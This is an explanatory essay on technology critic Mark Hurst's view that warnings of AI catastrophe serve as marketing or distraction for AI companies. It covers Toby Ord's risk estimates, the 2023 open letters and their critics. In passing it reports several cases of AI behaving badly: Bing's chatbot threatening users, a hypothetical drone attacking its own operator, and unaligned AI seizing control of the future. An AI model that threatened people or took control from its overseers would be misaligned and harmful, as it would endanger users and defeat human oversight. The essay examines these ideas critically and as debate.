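# Mark Hurst's view that warnings of AI catastrophe serve as industry marketing

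## Mark Hurst's work and the 2020 interview about human extinction

Mark Hurst is a technology consultant, newsletter writer and radio host in New York. Since 2017 he has used his weekly radio show, Techtonic, to criticise what he calls Big Tech (Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft). As part of that criticism, he argues that talk of artificial intelligence as alive, godlike or unstoppable flatters the companies that sell it and hides the harm they do now.

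That view contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The marketing argument is that warnings of catastrophe advertise AI by presenting it as immensely powerful. The distraction argument is that warnings of future catastrophe draw attention and regulation away from the harm that AI and its makers do now through surveillance, manipulation, scams, job loss and data centers. Many of the warnings come from the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, organisations and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some of them work inside the AI companies and some oppose those companies outright, so it is not obvious in advance who profits from a given warning.

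### From customer experience to "user exploitation"

Hurst holds two computer science degrees from MIT, according to Creative Good's *About Mark Hurst*. Before starting his own company, he was director of product development at Yoyodyne, an early internet marketing firm, according to Row's *Mark Hurst*. In 1997 he founded Creative Good, which advises companies on how to build better businesses by treating customers well. A profile on the website Edge, *Mark Hurst*, credits him with popularising the term "customer experience".

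Hurst's method is based on watching people. In an interview of about 2024 for the podcast Minter Dialogue, he said that "what do you want?" is the worst question a researcher can ask customers, because design is not their job. But customers can show how they get through a task better than anyone on the product team can. The researcher sits with them, observes, and identifies a need they could not have named. Hurst said that companies that skip this step launch the boss's pet project and lose millions on it.

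For about a decade Hurst thought the industry was listening. In *Why I'm losing faith in UX*, Hurst (2021) divides the history of online "user experience" design into three periods. From 1997 to 2007 companies paid to make their products better for customers. From 2008 to 2018 designers lost influence to executives who cared about data and quick profit. After he gave a talk at a large travel company in 2014, one of its designers took him aside and told him, "We're lying to our users." Management regularly ordered misleading screens because they raised profits. In the third period, according to Hurst, deception became the designers' job, and he renamed the discipline "user exploitation". His example is Amazon Prime. A Norwegian consumer group had complained that customers had to click through six pages to cancel, each nudging them to stay.

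Hurst's projects reflect this change of mood. Gel, a conference he started in 2003 on what makes an experience good, hosted Jimmy Wales's first talk about Wikipedia in 2005. Hurst suspended it after 2016. In 2017 he began Techtonic on the New York-area station WFMU to raise an alarm about where technology was headed, according to Gel's own history. He revived the conference on 2 and 3 October 2026, at a roller-skating rink in Accord, New York. His complaint had hardly changed by then. In the invitation, *Big announcement*, Hurst (2026) named "surveillance-and-AI tech platforms, run by oligarchs with unchecked power" as the threat. He told Chronogram (2026), a Hudson Valley magazine, that the largest companies "spend their time trying to exploit and manipulate people".

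Hurst wants to change who runs technology and how they make their money, but he does not object to technology itself or to profit. His model of a decent company is the old Hewlett-Packard, which in his account grew steadily while looking after its customers and workers. He sometimes uses AI himself for searches, checking the results against the original sources. In Plutopia News Network's *Mark Hurst* (2026), an interview published in November, he predicted that AI running on people's own computers would become "a normal technology like anything else".

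Someone with this history could easily come to hear a public warning as a sales message. Hurst had worked in marketing, and designers had told him privately that what their screens said was false. He was also reading product news this way long before chatbots. When the press praised Google Glass, Hurst (2013) pointed out in *The Google Glass feature no one is talking about* that the praise came from journalists for whom Google had arranged demonstrations. In the Minter Dialogue interview, he described thirty years of watching "wave after wave of technology" arrive on hype and then disappoint. Still, linking his career to his view of catastrophe warnings is an interpretation. Hurst himself explains his distrust more simply, saying he thinks it is wrong to make money by exploiting people.

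Knowing who gains from a statement does not show whether it is true. Hurst also has things to sell. Creative Good's *Services* page offers a presentation called "AI for Customers", and a standard ticket to the revived Gel cost $350.

### What Toby Ord meant by existential risk

In the spring of 2020, Hurst's show featured a warning from Toby Ord, an Oxford University philosopher with no technology to sell. Ord had just published *The Precipice*, a book about how humanity might destroy itself. An existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Ord's wording, in an interview with Lucas Perry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), is "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". That covers extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. It excludes many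 terrible events. Ord does not count the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, because civilisation survived.

Ord is also a founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Many of its members work on AI risk. He had earlier set up Giving What We Can, whose members had by then pledged more than $1.5 billion to charities. He described the movement to Perry as three groups. One looks beyond national borders to the global poor, another beyond humans to animals, and the third beyond the present generation. The third group's view, longtermism, is that improving the far future is a key moral priority and that preventing extinction is therefore very important.

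Ord argues against valuing people's welfare less because it occurs later. If welfare counted for one percent less with each year of delay, an older brother's life would matter more than a younger brother's otherwise identical life, which Ord considers absurd. If dates do not matter in themselves, the people who may live over millions of years matter enormously in total. Ord also raises the hard question of why those people could not look after their own interests, since they will probably be richer and more capable than anyone now alive. He answers that extinction cannot be undone, which makes it one of the few ways the present generation could fail everyone who might live later.

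Ord did not want the case to depend on huge numbers. He told Perry that multiplying a tiny chance of extinction by 10 to the power of 30 future people had always felt "a bit like a trick", though he could not find the faulty step. So he added other grounds, including the harm to people alive when disaster strikes and a debt to the earlier generations who handed civilisation down. A reader who rejects longtermism, from which Hurst later distanced himself, can still accept the first of these grounds.

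### The estimates, and how Ord reached them

*The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Toby Ord restated the main figures behind that total and said that none of them had changed much. The other figures appear in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a blog post by MichaelA from the effective altruism movement.

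| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human making, such as dystopia or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural risks, such as supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
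| All together | 1 in 6 |

The estimates for natural risks have the firmest basis, because humanity has survived those risks for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a one in 100 chance of wiping out the species each century, the odds of lasting that long would be about one in 500 million. If the chance were one in 10,000, the odds would be better than four in five. No such record exists for nuclear war or climate change. Ord finds it difficult to identify a direct path from either to extinction, but he thinks both would change the world so severely that nobody can be sure humanity would survive.

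Ord's one-in-ten figure for AI is a judgment. He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that AI agents had roughly an even chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. He then put the chance of catastrophe, given such AI, at about one in five, which gives one in ten overall. He conceded that the evidence was "far from watertight". He also warned in the book that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA thought even that margin suspiciously narrow for such a subject. Since AI accounts for more than half of Ord's one-in-six total, that total is only about as reliable as his guess about AI.

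The scope of the guess is also not quite clear. "Unaligned" AI normally means a system whose goals differ from those people intended, and Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control of the future. But MichaelA listed several other possibilities that the figure might or might not include. For instance, an AI could faithfully obey a power-hungry owner, or upset the balance between nuclear powers merely by working as intended. Ord writes that a system's builders might not be trying to match it to human values at all, and might have aims "such as winning wars or maximising profits".

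### The broadcast of 20 April 2020

Ord spent an hour on Techtonic in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, three years before the open letters of 2023 made AI and extinction front-page news. The show's web page, *Techtonic with Mark Hurst* (2020), has the playlist, Hurst's reading list and the comments that he and his listeners typed during the programme.

Hurst spent the first quarter of an hour on Big Tech. His lead item was a speech in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked Americans to be "a little bit grateful" to the companies whose tools were helping them through the pandemic. The next items were criticism of a plan by Apple and Google to trace infections through people's phones, and the question of whether the pandemic would bring mass surveillance to universities. When a listener urged everyone to remember all this the next time friends praised the tech giants,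 Hurst replied that Amazon had little patience with employees who asked too many questions.

The interview with Ord began just before 6:15 and filled most of the remaining time. Judging by the comments, it covered asteroids and supervolcanoes, then nuclear war, then pandemics, and reached AI near the end. Hurst called the list a "nightmare hierarchy". At 6:32 he told listeners to get ready for "THE SCARIEST part of the interview, in my opinion: pandemics". Ord estimated that AI was three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to end humanity's prospects, but it is unsurprising that Hurst, in New York in April 2020, found pandemics scarier.

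Hurst made two remarks about AI, both in reply to listeners. One listener wondered whether people could pull the plug, since AI needs power, and Hurst answered, "let's hope". Another asked seriously whether the Terminator films had been a premonition. Hurst replied at 6:57, "I think there are other risks from AI-related companies", and added, "look at our economy right now". He said he was "not so much" thinking of time-travelling robots.

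A line typed in a chat window in the last minutes of a show is weak evidence of a worked-out position, and Hurst did not say what about the economy worried him. Still, the direction of his thinking is clear enough, since he answered a question about machines by talking about companies. He had done much the same six minutes earlier, when the talk turned to vaccine conspiracy theories and he blamed YouTube and Facebook for "encouraging, spreading, & monetizing" them.

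Hurst also did not treat the subject of extinction as a sales pitch. He gave Ord about forty minutes, linked to the book and to Giving What We Can, and thanked a listener who pointed to a review of *The Precipice*. He was suspicious that evening of Schmidt, who was praising companies that included one he had spent years running. So Hurst's later hostility to talk of AI catastrophe cannot come from a simple refusal to think about the end of the world. One plausible reading, though Hurst did not say so that night, is that he was less suspicious of a warning from a philosopher than he would have been of the same warning from an AI company.

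The two men also agreed more about companies than the Terminator exchange suggests. In his 2024 talk Ord said he was "really worried" that a race between big tech companies would push AI laboratories into riskier releases and work against helpful regulation. Ord worries about the companies because they make a catastrophe more likely, while Hurst's criticism of them would hold even if no catastrophe came.

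## The chatbots and open letters of 2023, and the hype of 2024

In February 2023 journalists began publishing conversations with a chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot had produced threats and declarations of love. Kevin Roose had prompted it to adopt a character called Sydney, which reminded the columnist Ross Douthat partly of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only three months earlier, and people were still working out what such programs were.

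### "Sassy AIs are not the problem"

In *AI is creating the Play-Doh internet*, Hurst (2023) had just compared chatbots to the toy extruders that children use with modelling clay. In his comparison, OpenAI stuffs in Wikipedia, books and articles, and the program squeezes out a glop of text that may or may not be accurate. The reports of menacing replies from Bing did not fit easily with this picture. A week later, *Sassy AIs are not the problem* (Hurst, 2023) addressed the difficulty.

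Hurst, drawing on John Herrman of *New York* magazine, explained that chatbots produce expressions of love, hostility and paranoia because they are trained on web pages and Reddit threads that people had filled with those emotions. He called the result "a funhouse mirror", good for some entertainment, and asked readers not to "pretend that the mirror has come alive".

But some people want a chatbot to be alive, and Hurst's argument depends on them. Replika, a company that sells an "AI companion", had advertised its chatbot as a relief for men without girlfriends. When the company toned down the sexual content, users wrote that they felt lost. One said they had discovered that their refuge was artificial "because it was controlled by people". Hurst concluded that mistaking a machine for a living thing leaves people open to exploitation by the company that built it. The problem, as he saw it,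 was that half a dozen companies wanted to use chatbots to extend their "empires of surveillance and manipulation". He thought talk of chatbots coming alive was at best a sideshow that showed a poor grasp of the technology, and at worst "a useful tool for the Big Tech companies", because it drew attention away from them.

The Replika case supports this well. The users' attachment gave the company power over them, and they noticed only when the company used it. Hurst is less convincing when he moves from "the machine is not alive" to a claim about where the threat "really lies". A program without feelings can still do enormous damage, and Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, which Hurst had heard on his show in 2020, did not depend on machines having feelings. The extruder is also a badly outdated account of what AI can do. Hurst himself wrote five weeks later that the tools were showing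 "a surprising range of abilities".

In the column, Hurst claimed only that talk of a living chatbot was convenient for the companies. His examples of people talking this way were journalists and lonely customers, and he did not accuse Microsoft of planting the Sydney stories. The following week, in *Where are the customers’ chats?*, Hurst (2023) complained that press coverage was all about corporate profits and job losses, and said he had yet to hear from anyone why a customer would want a chatbot.

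A month later, Hurst (2023) questioned the companies' own language in *AI plus whatever*. Microsoft researchers had announced that they saw "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Hurst defined as the closest thing to human intelligence that a computer could possess. He told them to "stop sniffing their glue sticks". He noted that Bill Gates, who was calling AI the most revolutionary technology in decades, was hardly an objective observer. He objected to "the religious nature of the claims". He gave social media as an example of a tool that its owners had spoiled. In his view, it worked fine on the decentralised service Mastodon and on WFMU's comment board, but went wrong when predatory companies took it over.

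### How a warning could help the company that gives it

Gates was praising AI. It is less obvious how a company could gain by saying that its product might kill everyone. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, explained how on 31 March 2023 in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023). For someone in the position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Merchant wrote, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". Spelled out, the marketing argument has four steps:

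1. The head of an AI company warns that the technology could end humanity.
2. Listeners conclude that the technology must be immensely powerful.
3. Investors put in money, customers buy so as not to fall behind, and officials treat the company as one they have to consult.
4. The warning has therefore done the work of an advertisement.

The second step needs defending, because a warning normally puts buyers off. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes Merchant's reply that "scaring off customers isn't a concern" for a company whose product is fearsome power. That seems right about a manager who hopes to automate a department, but less so about a parent choosing software for a child. The third step requires the company to gain more than it loses, since frightened officials may also pass strict laws. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer, suggested why a company might accept that risk. As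 the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) recounts, social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation and then gained a say when legislators wrote it.

The distraction argument, which is nearer to what Hurst wrote in February, runs differently:

1. The public, journalists and lawmakers can attend to only so much at once.
2. Warnings about a future machine take up some of their attention.
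3. Without the warnings, they would have spent that attention on what AI companies do now.
4. The companies therefore face less scrutiny and weaker laws for their present conduct.

A column in The Markup (2024) gives examples of what might go unnoticed, including a scoring system for subsidised housing in Los Angeles and software in Wisconsin that predicts which pupils will drop out. The third step is doubtful, because people who stop reading about extinction may not read about housing algorithms instead, and people frightened by the extinction story may become interested in AI generally. A law meant for future systems could also apply to present ones, for instance by requiring outside audits.

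Neither argument depends on anyone lying. An executive who sincerely fears the product can still advertise it by saying so, and a professor with no shares in any company can still draw attention away from a story about housing. The professor's warning might even be the better advertisement, because listeners have no commercial motive to suspect. The fact that disinterested scientists also give warnings is therefore evidence against deliberate deception, but the warnings may still help the companies. To call a warning a "ploy", a critic needs evidence of what the speaker believed or wanted, while the claim that it is useful rests on what happened to investment, attention or law.

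### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The two best-known warnings of 2023 asked for very different things. One of them, the pause letter, came from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit whose podcast had interviewed Ord. It is dated 22 March 2023 and reached the newspapers a week later. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to enforce. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market.

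Some of the letter used the kind of language Hurst had been objecting to. The signers wrote of "digital minds" that even their creators could not control, and of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They cited the "sparks" paper, which Hurst had mocked, as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans. But they also asked about propaganda and lost jobs, demanded liability for harm that AI causes, and insisted that nobody delegate such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase consistent with Hurst's views.

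By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Prominent signers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, also signed. Hurst had just quoted with approval Marcus's joke about Microsoft's "press release, masquerading as science". Three DeepMind researchers signed, as did Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of the image-generator company Stability AI, but executives of the major AI companies did not, according to the Los Angeles Times. Musk was soon reported to be backing a rival to ChatGPT, which gave sceptics a reason to doubt his motives. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell University professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that a pause was a good idea but that the letter was vague and did not take the regulatory problems seriously.

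The extinction statement, which David Krueger of the University of Cambridge had proposed, is one sentence of 22 words. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released it on 30 May 2023. Its signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not call for any specific action.

This time the company chiefs signed. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with executives from Microsoft and Google, but no leader from Meta. Many of the more than 350 signatories had no AI company to promote, including professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. Bengio and Russell signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field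 who had left Google earlier that year to speak freely about the dangers, also signed. Executives risked very little by signing because the sentence was so broad. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his bleak predictions, said it sounded true whether one thought the problem was more or less under control or expected AI to kill everyone by default.

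### What Hurst was broadcasting meanwhile

Hurst appears to have published no comment on either document in 2023, partly because other people hosted Techtonic on the two Mondays after the pause letter made the news. On 5 June, in the first show after the extinction statement, Hurst interviewed the writer David Auerbach about AI, digital identity apps and Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. The horse is a good comparison for chatbots as Hurst sees them. He and Auerbach may have discussed the extinction statement on air, but the episode's title does not mention it.

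In the notes for later shows, Hurst turned to other subjects, evidently following his own advice about where to look. In July, *Surveillance roundup* (Hurst, 2023) covered shops that ban customers by facial recognition and criminals who imitate a grandson's voice to ask for money. Later that month, *Bruce Schneier, author, "A Hacker's Mind"* (Hurst, 2023) linked to a report that a story about an AI drone attacking its own operator was only a "thought experiment". In December, *What tech is hiding* (Hurst, 2023) discussed fake writers at *Sports Illustrated* and Facebook's failure to remove paedophiles.

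He was still interested in catastrophe. On 22 May, eight days before the extinction statement, Hurst (2023) spent an hour in *Cybersecurity and "how the world ends"* on attacks that could shut down power grids or poison water supplies. His notes include a long passage from Marcus about people who had given unreliable chatbots access to the internet and to source code. Marcus imagined "some fool" connecting such a program to a train network and sending 500 trains off bridges. He thought each of these scenarios was unlikely, but together they made him nervous. In them, AI causes a disaster because people trusted it with too much, and it does not have to be alive or especially clever.

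Any account of Hurst's view of the two letters is therefore an inference from his columns. The extinction statement fits the February column fairly well, because in it executives of companies he distrusted warned of a future machine and did not mention surveillance or manipulation. The pause letter fits badly, since its signers wanted the companies to halt for six months, which would hardly have helped Microsoft. Hurst would probably have disliked the letter's language about minds but agreed with much of what the signers demanded.

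### The critics of 2023 and the signers' reply

Other critics were more outspoken on the day the extinction statement came out. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harm AI does to people now, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", and the word "disguised" implies intent. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, compared the signers to a man in a quarrel who shouts "hold me back!" and called this a form of bluffing, but he was milder than Baker about their motives: "They mean well. Most of them." Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that "AI bros" were screaming about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why people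 would release and keep improving a technology that frightened them so much.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, whom Google had pushed out in 2019, told Fast Company that the public would know the warnings were not theatre "when they quit their jobs, unplug the data centers" and act to stop AI development. Hinton had quit, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not, and by her test this counts against them. They could answer that a company that stops alone hands its lead to a rival, but two months earlier the pause letter had called for all the leading laboratories to stop together, and none of the three had signed it.

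Whittaker also thought that such statements pulled the debate away from lost jobs, copyright and privacy. Fast Company pointed out that Altman had that month told the US Senate that the government might license AI developers, and had threatened to withdraw OpenAI's services from the European Union if it "overregulated" AI. The magazine suggested that he might prefer rules about distant risks that Congress was unlikely to pass soon. This is the most specific evidence any of these critics offered, though it concerns one man and requires guessing his motives.

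Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, answered the charge of distraction the same day. He wrote in a tweet, reported by CNN (2023), that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice was not "either/or" but "yes/and". He thought it would be reckless to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. His organisation described misuse and misinformation as immediate risks in its press release.

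Hendrycks was right that nobody has to choose between the two concerns, and many signers plainly held both. But the distraction argument is about how legislators and editors spend their limited time, and they may neglect present harms even if every signer would rather they did not. The dispute has changed little since. In May 2026 Bender was still telling the BBC that AI companies were distracting people from environmental damage and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

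### "What if no one wants AI?"

By 2024 Hurst was writing less about whether chatbots were alive and more about whether anybody would buy them. The "sassy" column had already quoted the writer Cory Doctorow calling chatbots the successor to cryptocurrency "pump-and-dumps". Weak demand would give companies a motive for the marketing Hurst describes, since a company whose product sells easily has little need to make grand claims about it.

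In *What if no one wants AI?*, broadcast on 23 September, Hurst (2024) set out his case in three parts. He began with signs that the AI bubble was "ready to pop". One study had found that shoppers were less willing to buy a television or a vacuum cleaner when its description mentioned AI. In a survey, 96 percent of bosses expected AI to make workers more productive, while 77 percent of workers said it made them less so. He then turned to products that nobody seemed to have asked for, such as a $10,000 basketball hoop with a screen and a camera. A reporter who went to see one in a New York park found that it had no internet connection, while two friends played at the ordinary hoops nearby.

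The last part covered what would happen if AI spread anyway. Hurst quoted Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, who told investors that constant AI surveillance would keep citizens "on their best behavior". He also cited an estimate that data centers run by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple might emit more than seven times what the companies reported. His final item was a report in *The Economist* about AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. So even a programme about unwanted gadgets ended with a possible catastrophe, and the danger again lay in what people might hand over to a machine.

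Four days later he made the forecast outright in Creative Good's *Full of slop until the bubble pops* (2024): "The AI bubble is going to pop." A start-up had just raised $8.2 million for software that takes notes at veterinary appointments, which reminded him of Pets.com, a company that famously failed in the dotcom crash. He expected more "slop", meaning low-quality machine-made text and pictures, until the bubble popped. A science fiction magazine had already had to pause submissions because so many people were sending in stories written by ChatGPT. Hurst gave no date for the crash and said that nobody could.

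He was especially struck that Goldman Sachs had published a gloomy report on AI spending, because he thought the bank would happily have promoted AI if that had looked profitable. He distrusts Gates by the same test, which gives a statement more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests and less when it serves them. Applied consistently, the test would also count in favour of Hinton, who gave up a job at Google to give his warning.

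Just over two years later, the bubble had not popped, and Anthropic's revenue had multiplied. Hurst had given no date, so his forecast could still come true. His suggestion that no one wants AI has held up less well, because customers were paying for it. Hurst could reply that many of those customers were employers, and that the survey he quoted in 2024 found bosses far keener on AI than the people they expected to use it.

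## Godlike AI and the end of the world in Hurst's columns of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Hurst interviewed the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna about their new book on AI hype. Bender had ridiculed the extinction statement two years earlier. In Creative Good's *Let's call AI something else* (2025), Hurst took up their claim that "AI" is "a marketing term" and does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. He thought the trick was circular, since companies say "AI" to get people excited about "AI".

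Bender (2026) explains the reasoning in a later paper. A single technology that could handle protein folding, play chess and translate would appear to learn flexibly. According to Bender, these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, and their shared label makes them look like one. This description fits a protein-folding program, but it fits current chatbots poorly, because a single model translates, writes software and works through mathematics.

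Bender and Hanna recommend replacing "AI" with something ridiculous, and Hurst liked "SALAMI", a joke acronym. Asking whether a SALAMI will have emotions sounds absurd, but so does asking whether one could get into someone's bank account, a possibility Hurst took seriously a year later.

### Boosters and doomers

Bender and Hanna are as suspicious of frightening claims about AI as of hopeful ones. The publisher's summary of their book, *The AI Con*, lists the fear of an AI takeover among the "symptoms of the hype". In *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a KQED podcast interview, Hanna recalled that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked guests at a Senate forum in late 2023 for their "P(doom)", the probability they gave to AI wiping out humanity. Hanna thought this was the wrong question when automated systems were already helping to choose targets in Gaza.

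In the same interview Bender said "doomerism is another kind of AI hype", because a system that could kill everyone must be very powerful. She described boosters and doomers as two sides of one coin, since both say AI is real, imminent and inevitable and differ only on whether it will solve every problem or kill everyone.

This describes a company chief who warns of extinction while building the next model, but not the people who signed the pause letter, who would have had no reason to ask for a pause if they thought AI inevitable. Hanna argued that boosters and doomers are often the same people, and gave as an example Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humanity may die out. She said that he worked at OpenAI, but he had left in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, so his case counts against her argument.

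Hurst did not adopt the pairing of boosters and doomers at first. His June column attacks boosters, such as those who promise that AI will solve climate change while its data centers make the problem worse, but does not mention doomers.

### Thiel's Armageddon

Hurst turned to the end of the world that September because Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, was giving four lectures on the Antichrist at the Commonwealth Club in California. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Thiel told his audience that fearing or regulating technology would hasten the Antichrist's coming.

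In Creative Good's *My view of the future vs. Peter Thiel's* (2025), Hurst noted that Thiel's view put him on the Antichrist's side, since he wants antitrust action and privacy rules. He wrote, "I don't think we're at a junction of cosmic importance." Societies have needed reforms for centuries, he argued, and any reform worth fighting for takes a generation or more. He found it a remarkable coincidence that the end of time would come when it was convenient for Thiel.

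Although Hurst was writing about Thiel, this is also the closest he comes to answering longtermism. Toby Ord called his book *The Precipice* because he thinks humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, and Hurst distrusts people who place history's decisive moment in their own lifetimes. His distrust is a good reason to ask for strong evidence, but it cannot settle whether Ord is right, since some generation had to be the first to live with nuclear weapons.

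Thiel and the AI safety community both talk about the end of the world, but they disagree about regulating AI. Thiel uses the apocalypse to argue against regulation, while the pause letter asked governments to step in if the laboratories would not stop. By Thiel's reasoning, the letter's signers are on the Antichrist's side, as Hurst is.

### Newton's gravity and $17 trillion

Hurst made his most careful argument about the industry's claims in Creative Good's *How the powerful want us to see AI* (12 February 2026). He began with Isaac Newton. According to the historian Peter Dear, whom Hurst had interviewed that week, the English authorities of the early 1700s held that God imposed gravity on passive matter from above, just as rulers impose laws on a population that has no say. This reading helped Newton's physics win acceptance in England, because it supported the church and the political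 order. In France, according to Hurst, Voltaire preferred to think that gravity came from the objects themselves, which suggested that power belonged to the people.

Hurst believes that powerful people are now doing the same with AI, another discovery that few understand well. Whenever an AI system does something new, boosters ask whether it is sentient, deserves rights, or is godlike enough to replace most jobs. In each case, Hurst wrote, they hope the public will accept yes as the answer, since it benefits them.

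Hurst's main example was *Something Big Is Happening*, a widely read essay by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company. Shumer quoted a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that models "substantially smarter than almost all humans at almost all tasks" were on track for 2026 or 2027. "Let that land for a second," Shumer told his readers, and he asked whether such a system could really be unable to do most office jobs. Hurst repeated Shumer's phrase when he pointed out that an AI chief executive had written a viral essay about the wonders of AI and cited another AI chief executive as his authority.

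Hurst then added up the worth of the five most valuable public companies, which were Nvidia, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Nvidia alone was worth $4.5 trillion. He concluded that over $17 trillion was "tied up in convincing us" that these companies' AI was the most important technology ever created. That overstates their stake in AI, because the figure also includes the value of iPhones, Windows and Amazon's warehouses, but even a fraction of it would be a powerful motive. Hurst expected the gamble on AI to fail, but he thought the oligarchs had only to "maintain the ruse long enough for them to get paid", and he compared this to the financial crisis of 2008.

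Hurst concluded, "Hence the self-serving interpretation of AI that's sentient, all-powerful, godlike, inevitable." He himself saw AI as "essentially just advanced statistical computation" and thought it could bring real benefits if a handful of unethical companies did not dominate it.

Newton was right about gravity, which weakens the analogy. Dear's story shows powerful people attaching a convenient meaning to a true discovery, so it gives no reason to think that AI is less capable than its makers say. Voltaire's reading also suited his own politics. Hurst's criticism is well founded for words like "godlike" and "inevitable", which serve the sellers and are hard to test. But Amodei's prediction concerns how well models will perform by a certain date, so it can turn out true or false regardless of who gains from it.

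The column is mainly about promises of power, and Hurst did not mention extinction in it. The threat in Shumer's essay helps to sell the product, since an office worker who fears being replaced may well pay for an AI subscription to keep up. A warning of extinction does not work the same way, because no customer can buy protection from it. Hurst's reasoning explains why a company would say that AI will be immensely powerful, but not why it would add that AI is deadly.

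### Machine gods and self-fulfilling predictions

In May 2026 Pope Leo published an encyclical of roughly 40,000 words that warned of a "Babel syndrome", including the idolatry of profit. The encyclical delighted Hurst, who had recently tried and failed to sell a book about Babel and the worship of AI. In Creative Good's *The pope and the machine god* (2026), he contrasted the pope's warning with a *New York Times* report on how people in San Francisco talked about AI. One chief executive told the newspaper that people there said "matter-of-factly" that they wanted to build a machine God. A founder of A.G.I. House, a $68 million mansion used for meetings and hackathons, compared AI to the Second Coming. Hurst wrote that he could not see "a pile of linear algebra" as a god, or even as sentient.

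The report is good evidence that such talk exists, but it fits poorly with the "ruse" Hurst had described in February, because the chief executive insisted that nobody was joking. People who sincerely expect a machine God may be deluded, and their faith may make their companies rich, but they are not deceiving anyone about what they believe.

Hurst also objected to a speech by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who appeared beside the pope when the encyclical was announced. Olah, who studies what happens inside AI models, said that his team kept finding things that were "mysterious, even unsettling", including internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". Hurst paraphrased this as "our AI sure seems alive", which omits the word "functionally". Olah was saying that certain states play a role in the program similar to the role of emotions in a person,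 which can be true even if the program feels nothing. Hurst could fairly reply that many listeners would miss the distinction, and that Anthropic gains if they do.

In his July Creative Good column, "Big Tech predicts the future, to our detriment", Hurst opened with the computer scientist Alan Kay's saying that the best way to predict the future is to invent it. The column's title suggests a more pessimistic reading, in which companies announce the future they want so that everyone else will give in to it. Two months later, after a week of alarming statements from tech executives, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz made a similar point in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026). Véliz advised readers not to panic at a claim such as a ten percent chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, but to ask who is making the prediction, who benefits if people believe it,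 and what data support it.

### Hurst's own catastrophe

By September 2026 Hurst was writing about the end of the world himself. He had interviewed the journalist Gil Duran about *The Nerd Reich*, a book on what its subtitle calls "Silicon Valley Fascism and the War on Democracy". The book came out in August and entered the *New York Times* bestseller list at number three, according to Dave Troy's *Nerd Reich Redux with Gil Durán* (2026). Duran often says that explaining American politics without the radicalised billionaires is like explaining 9/11 without mentioning Al-Qaeda.

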